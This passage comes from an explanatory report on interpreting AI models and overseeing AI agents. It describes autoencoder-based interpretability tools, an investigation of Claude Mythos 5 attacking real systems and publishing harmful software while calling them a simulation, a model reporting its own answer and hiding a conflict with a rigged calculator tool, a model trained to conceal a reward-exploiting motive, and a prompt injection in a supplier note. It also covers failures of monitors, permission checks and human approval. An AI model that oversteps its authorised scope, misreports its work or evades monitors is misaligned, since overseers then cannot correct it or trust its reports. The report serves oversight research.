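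If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a roughly 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

### Reading internal activity

As a language model processes each fragment of text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Activations carry the information that the model computes with, so they may reveal what its writing leaves out, but they are difficult to turn into something a person can understand.

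A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation *h* into a few parts from a fixed dictionary:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a pattern, or "feature", that the autoencoder has learned, and nearly all the *a*s are zero. A researcher looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "recipes with chocolate". Because the method is simple arithmetic, it has little room to invent things. But the dictionary may lack the concept that matters, and the label may be wrong.

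An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer and hope it will also be right in others. The question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles with a simple method, rewording the questions moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. They also found that the oracles could be confidently wrong. One, given a model's activations from a query about electronic locks, gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

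### How a natural language autoencoder works

The tool that detected unwritten signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 is a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It consists of two additional copies of the model under study and needs neither a fixed dictionary nor a question. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

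If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, training aims to minimize

*L* = the average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the copy. The training has four steps:

1. The researchers prepare both copies, because an unprepared verbalizer writes nonsense. They record the activation at the end of many pieces of text and have another model summarise each piece. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
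2. The verbalizer describes a batch of new activations.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds each activation from its description, and the software measures the error.
4. The software adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error and adjusts the verbalizer to make descriptions with small errors more likely. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat many times.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

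1 − *L* / (the average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A score of 0 means the rebuilt activations are no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means they are a perfect copy. The autoencoders score 0.3 to 0.4 after preparation alone and 0.6 to 0.8 when finished. At 0.7, the rebuilt activations miss 30% of the variation, and the cause of an action could be in the missing part.

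The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must contain information about it. But the training doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing truthful or even readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

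The preparation may still bias the descriptions. To write the summaries, the other model had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text, so the verbalizer starts out imitating one model's guesses about another. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### Testing the descriptions

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next one, the verbalizer's description already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse"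 or "house". This steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, but it shows that the description captured something that affected what the model wrote.

In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the researchers similarly replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than a random change of activity. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't contain the answer the model then gave.

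A harder test was to find a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. In an earlier blind exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a model of this kind and four other teams tried to discover what was wrong with it. This time the investigators were AI agents. According to Anthropic, agents that had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the autoencoder found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

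That is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that agents that could search the texts from the model's early training did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder did not improve their results. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. At a later layer, it picked up individual habits but not the motive behind them.

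### False statements in the descriptions

A substantial share of the verbalizer's statements are false, and further training doesn't reduce that share. In the rhyme test, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can catch that kind of mistake by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a statement about the model's reasoning.

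Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer was more often right about broad themes than about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring points in the text. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to establish whether any single claim was true. A deeper problem is that the verbalizer, itself a language model, may infer a plausible story that goes beyond what the activation contains.

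The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens, or word fragments, for each activation, so reading the activations at every point in a text becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Investigators of a long run must choose which activations to read, and they may miss the relevant ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they check in other ways. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model began writing in it. One prompt mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

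The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The explanation is convincing because it led to a correct prediction about separate evidence. Retraining the model without those examples would be an even stronger test.

A second case is closer to the invoice agent's work. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers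 concluded that it had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An invoice agent with the same habit might report the total it expected when the bank had returned a different one.

### Why Claude Mythos 5 continued

The most serious of the four incidents shows how an explanation can change as evidence comes in. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to solve a hacking exercise against a fictional company. Once on the real internet, it published harmful software in a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then entered a real company's database. Throughout the incident, it mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

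On 30 July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said a deeper analysis was under way. In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

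The investigators first asked whether the model could have recognised the evidence. They showed each tool result from the run, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real or simulated.

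They also interrupted the run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and later to nearly zero. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators would not read the reply, and in 13% otherwise.

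The reruns were the most direct test of the July explanation. If the model had acted because it thought the internet was a simulation, evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop. Investigators added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns.

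Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more likely to continue.

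The internal evidence was weaker. The model referred to a simulation during 234 of its actions, and for 44 of those the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included signs that the system was real. In 4% of the model's answers to questions, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that it was making excuses to continue. But Anthropic admits that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may only have summarised its text.

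Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. It also looked for a cause in the model's training but found no definite one. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so this stage of training did not seem to encourage them. The investigators can therefore say what would have changed the model's actions in this run, but not why it was so prone to acting this way.

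Other language models classified most of the answers behind these findings, and staff couldn't check them all, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. The findings are also limited because Anthropic was investigating its own product, although it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

Anthropic says it in practice trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. For claims about causes, the reruns seem to deserve more weight, since the explanation Anthropic withdrew had come from the model's own words. The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

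### Whether the target was real or permitted

Claude Opus 4.7's mistake resembled the invoice agent's. Claude was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with a nearly identical name, and attacked that instead. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation could not explain the attack. It was still unclear whether the model disregarded its lack of permission or assumed it had permission.

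Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript just before the attack. The rates below are for any action against the real company, including just reading its public pages.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns with action against the company |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | about 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
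| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but clear signs that access was forbidden made a large difference. An overseer could act on this explanation because the original instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The same remedy would have been less reliable for Mythos 5, which often ignored a reminder from a few turns earlier. An explanation of one model's behaviour may therefore not apply to the next, even in a similar situation.

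Repeated runs can show how often a failure occurs without explaining it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model exceeded the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

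### Narrower aims for interpretability

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, once hoped to break a network into understandable parts and show how those parts together produce everything it does. Two leading teams have since moved away from this ambitious goal.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith and seven colleagues wrote in December 2025, describes how a team at Google DeepMind moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now tries to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, chooses those that suit its skills, and measures its progress empirically.

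Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey explains that it now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the need for partial accounts has grown because developers want to catch misbehaviour that a model's writing doesn't reveal, and because incidents such as the one with Mythos 5 have created demand for investigations into causes. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

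A partial explanation may be enough for the company to stop its agent from confusing Hansen with Hanson, but it is unlikely to establish limits on what a model can do.

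## Whether an explanation helps to predict the next action

Suppose the company's developer concludes that the invoice agent paid Hanson Print instead of Hansen Print because the names were similar and the invoice had no supplier number. The finance director must now decide whether the agent may pay next month's invoices, which come from other suppliers and in other formats. The explanation helps only if the director can use it to tell which of those invoices the agent is likely to get wrong. Hempel held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and researchers now test explanations of AI systems in a similar way.

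### Counterfactual simulatability

An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets an observer predict what the system would do on a changed input. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to explain themselves, describes a hypothetical model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The rule is bad because the model would refuse a history question about a bomb used in the Second World War and answer a dangerous request that avoided the word. But an overseer who knew the rule could predict both mistakes.

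The test involves the model under study and a predictor, which may be a person or another AI model. It has five steps:

1. The model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers choose a slightly different case.
3. The predictor sees the original case, the decision and the new case, and predicts what the model will decide.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation as well.
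5. The researchers run the model on the new case and check both predictions.

Step 3 is necessary because a predictor can often do well without any explanation, for example by assuming that the decision will stay the same. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ the accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

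(*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀).

A gain of 1 means that the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative number means that they make predictions less accurate overall.

Suppose the invoice agent can either pay an invoice or refer it to the clerk. The developer changes one or two details in each of 100 old invoices, and the clerk predicts the agent's decision on each. The clerk gets 80 right without explanations and 86 with them. The errors fall from 20 to 14, so the normalized gain is 6/20, or 30%. If the clerk had gone from 50 right to 56, the gain would be only 12%, because the six fewer errors would be out of 50.

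The gain is also a net figure. The clerk may have corrected ten wrong predictions and made four right ones wrong, and a finance director would want to know which invoices those four were.

### Self-explanations of simple decisions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since surpassed. The models made yes-or-no decisions from short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whom a car should hit when it can't avoid everyone. For most tasks, the changed cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol level. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results of five AI predictors.

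Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Some errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness doesn't account for most of the shortfall from 100%.

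The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, to between 28% and 33%. So a model's own explanation contained some information that the other model's lacked, but most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could also supply. If the same is true of the invoice agent, a clerk who reads its explanations mostly learns how language models generally handle such invoices.

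Some explanations, which Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading", led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These explanations made up 5% to 15% of the total, depending on the model. The smallest models had the highest rates, and GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7%.

In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it avoided active measures on principle. When the researchers swapped the genders, the principle still required the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Because the explanation sounded like a general rule, anyone who relied on it would have confidently predicted the wrong action.

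Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts that matter most to the task. When models estimated people's incomes, for instance, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex or age made no difference. So misleading explanations don't mean that models usually hide a bias.

The average gain was 43% on the diabetes cases but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations didn't help at all. The models also had no obvious reason to misreport their reasoning. An agent trying to get a forbidden payment approved would have such a reason, and these results don't show how useful its explanations would be.

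### Behaviour found in ordinary use

The experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues renamed two inputs in a piece of code came from a larger project, published in August 2026. They built an automated pipeline, called CHIVE, that looks for surprising behaviour and tests what causes it. It has four stages:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
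2. Another model reads the answers and flags any unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. An AI investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how much the behaviour changed. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits, including some that test rival explanations.
4. A separate check scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

An investigation costs about two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study. In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused the change, and the story stayed a comedy when the investigator replaced "I'm hooked on" with "I love".

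A model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its written reasoning, it said it chose the show because it was popular. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers. An invoice agent might similarly say it chose a supplier by name when it had taken the first search result. A clerk who believed this explanation would not expect reordering the results to send the payment to a different supplier.

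Karvonen and colleagues then used the measured effects to test three tools that read a model's internal activity: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A predictor read a transcript and a proposed edit, and gave the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had changed it by at most 15. They left out the cases in between.

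The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about the model Gemma-3-27B. Each figure is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
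| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript did, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also found no improvement when they studied a second model or let the predictor use the tools more often.

The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. They explicitly stated the cause for only three (0.6%) of the 479 true claims, those whose edit did change the behaviour. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the true claims but also for 30% of the false ones, and added almost nothing to what the predictor could already get from the transcript.

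The descriptions also made the predictor more likely to expect that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. An overseer with the same tendency would be more likely to miss that a small change in an invoice could alter a payment.

One failure involved a tool call much like the invoice agent's. A user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name. But "xqc" was the default value in the instructions for an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped using it when the researchers changed that default. The predictor had been closer to the right answer before it used the autoencoder.

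Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommended such descriptions mainly as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues also tested this use on four of the published cases, including the answers in Russian and the rigged calculator. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time, so in these cases a developer might have reached the same hypothesis without the tool.

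Predicting an edit's effect isn't useful in itself, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues treat the task as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected what a model did. Poor results on the task, where researchers can check the answers, are a reason for caution about explanations that address those questions.

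### People and AI models as predictors

Most of these experiments use AI predictors, but an overseer may be a person, such as a clerk overseeing an invoice agent. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. They saw its answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and guessed its answer to a related one. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. With 100 questions of each type, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence was 3.21 on a five-point scale without explanations and 4.38 with them.

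The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a criterion that GPT-4 uses again, rather than only a plausible detail. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, which helped a volunteer predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

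In the same study, explanations appeared to help AI predictors far more, by about 15 percentage points for a strong predictor and 30 for a weak one. But the AI predictors, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, the weak predictor guessed on 44% of questions without explanations and 77% with them, while its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 81% to 85%. Much of its improvement therefore came from answering more often.

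An AI predictor can also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied models that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. They chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would match the model's answer 50% of the time. Predictors that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Adding explanations changed these scores little.

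Replacing the categories' names with labels such as "Class_1" stops a predictor from doing this, but Poché and colleagues found that the best-scoring "explanation" was then just the category's hidden name, which gives no information about how the model decides. They recommend including this empty explanation in every test to help interpret the scores, and using more cases in which the model is wrong. A predictor that works out what the invoice agent should do will be right whenever the agent is right, but it will miss the mistakes that the company needs to predict.

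How much an explanation helps also depends on its form. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had an AI predict three models' answers to questions about short passages. Reasoning that the models wrote before answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while justifications written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4.5. But the reasoning also contained information about the passage. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18, so about three-quarters of the improvement had little to do with that model in particular.

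An explanation can be well written without being useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested fluent explanations of a program that forecasts a household's electricity use. The explanations didn't improve AI judges' accuracy on any of five tasks, but they made the judges more confident. A control experiment showed that the mere presence of text caused this increase. When the program received unusual inputs, judges with an explanation were worse at spotting unreliable forecasts than judges without one. These judges were AI models standing in for people, so clerks might react differently, but Hong and Roth's volunteers also gained far more confidence than accuracy.

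### Why the results differ

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that models wrote themselves, whereas Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested tools that read models' internal activity. This can't fully explain their different results, because Karvonen and colleagues also tested self-explanations from two models. Explanations produced without special training did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a fairly small model to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations produced after training on the results of past investigations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

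The type of behaviour is probably more important. A patient's record has perhaps ten named features, and each changed case alters one or two of them, so an explanation that mentions age and cholesterol will often cover the change. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a behaviour may be any phrase, the order of a list or a default value in an unrelated tool. The pipeline also selects behaviour that looks strange, and a sensible-sounding explanation of such behaviour is less likely to be right. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the contrast.

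The invoice agent may decide whether to refer an invoice to the clerk based on a few fields, such as the amount and the order number, and its own explanations may be fairly informative about that decision. But a supplier's email is free text, so the tests on ordinary conversations are a better guide to how the agent will respond to it.

The tools for reading internal activity have done better at finding behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, such as the hidden motive behind the chocolate in recipes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, such narrow training tends to leave signs of a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong. When behaviour arises naturally, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, and the tools pick it up along with everything else. An agent reading an invoice from Hansen Print will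 show activity related to printing and suppliers. A tool that can uncover an implanted motive may therefore fail to explain why the agent paid Hanson.

The evidence also conflicts on whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations suggests that they do. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other, and found that neither was better at predicting itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that such privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

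### Testing an explanation before relying on it

An overseer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it on cases that were not used to produce it. The company's developer could collect 40 other pairs of suppliers with similar names and write down what the agent would do with each pair if the explanation is right. It would often confuse the two suppliers when an invoice has no supplier number, and rarely when it has one. The developer could then run the agent on all 40 pairs with its access to the bank removed. A clerk who has not read the explanation should predict the same cases, because if the clerk's predictions are just as accurate, the explanation has not helped with prediction.

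If the predictions hold, the director has grounds to let the agent pay invoices that have a supplier number and to send the rest to the clerk. The runs are the evidence for this permission, but the developer used the explanation to choose which runs to make. The director can also use the explanation to decide what to do about a supplier that was not in the test, although the director should trust it less in that case.

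The amount of evidence needed depends on what the director wants to do with the explanation. If the explanation is wrong, adding a check because of it wastes some of the clerk's time, but removing a check may lose the company up to 5,000 euros on each misdirected payment. Even in the simple decisions that Mayne and colleagues studied, where explanations helped most, at least one in twenty explanations was highly misleading. The agent's own account of why it paid Hanson may therefore be enough reason to start checking similar names, but not to stop checking them.

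## What people notice when asked to approve an action

A clerk who approves the invoice agent's payments one at a time can stop a wrong payment only by noticing that it is wrong. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much people notice when an agent asks for their approval.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before it made an automatic check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

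The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check let through, and 110 got past both. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the check's would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse as requests accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed level. The testers' decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Some of the decline may have another cause, because testers who approve without reading get through more requests and so may be more common among those who reached 50.

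Other studies suggest that people often approve requests just to get rid of them. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

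If the company's clerk did no better than the testers, and the agent got four payments a month wrong, the clerk would stop about one wrong payment every two months. At the 5% rate, the clerk would stop about one every five months. A real clerk might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake.

People also seem to catch a larger share of unsafe actions when those actions are more common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. The two experiments differ in many ways, but someone who finds that half the requests are unsafe has good reason to keep checking. The invoice agent's clerk, with one wrong payment in fifty, is closer to the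 position of Anthropic's testers.

### Approvals and harm in real sessions

People approve 97% of Claude Code's single permission requests in real use. This doesn't prove they are careless, because approving 97% would be correct if 97% were harmless. The controlled experiment is better evidence of inattention, since every tester saw a command that deserved refusal.

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a score of at least 7 on a ten-point scale. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with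 the automatic check.

These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose each method leads to six seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000. If the safety systems flag 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the methods are equally safe. Users also chose their own method, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

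Anthropic published all these results to justify a change to its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The sessions are therefore only weak evidence for the check, but the experiment is stronger evidence because the testers and the check judged the same commands.

### What the automatic check misses

The check is a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), this model does not see the agent's own comments, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage reasons about them before deciding.

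In an early test, this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the developers examined, the system identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the stored history of the code.

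An outside test found much higher error rates when instructions were vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied the automatic checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved it. Across tasks with vague instructions, the three checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope.

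Of the 143 actions of this kind, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Adding a sentence that stated the scope reduced the share of those actions the checks approved from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents then repeated the tasks 384 times with the scope stated and never proposed an action outside it. Without this sentence, stronger models gave no consistent improvement.

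The check is therefore good at recognising commands that are dangerous in almost any setting, but it can't enforce a limit that nobody has stated. A payment of 4,000 euros to an approved supplier looks harmless to a person or a model without the information that the company has already paid the bill. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### What an approval request shows

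Some approvals fail because the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a short program doesn't show what the program will delete.

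Hossain and colleagues give an example similar to the invoice agent's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains records the user wanted to keep private.

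To test whether more information helps, they divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
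| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A clerk who spent 33 seconds on each of the invoice agent's 200 monthly payments would need less than two hours a month, while a programmer who spent that long on each of 100 daily requests would need almost an hour a day. So approving each action is more realistic for payments than for programming, provided the screen shows the invoice, the order and what the company has already paid.

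### Plans, single requests and standing rules

Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presents. One explanation is that a plan describes the whole task while the user is still thinking about what they want, but a single request arrives in the middle of the work, when refusing it causes a delay. If so, people may judge more carefully when they approve larger units of work less often.

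The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because the plan is dangerous, and they may ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult. Anthropic hid its dangerous command in a single request, so its experiment did not measure how many people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

An agent may also depart from an approved plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in 2025. The developers put effort into planning with their agents but rarely watched them work. When reviewing the results, many treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. In the auditor example, the original plan could have been sound, because the hidden instructions took effect later.

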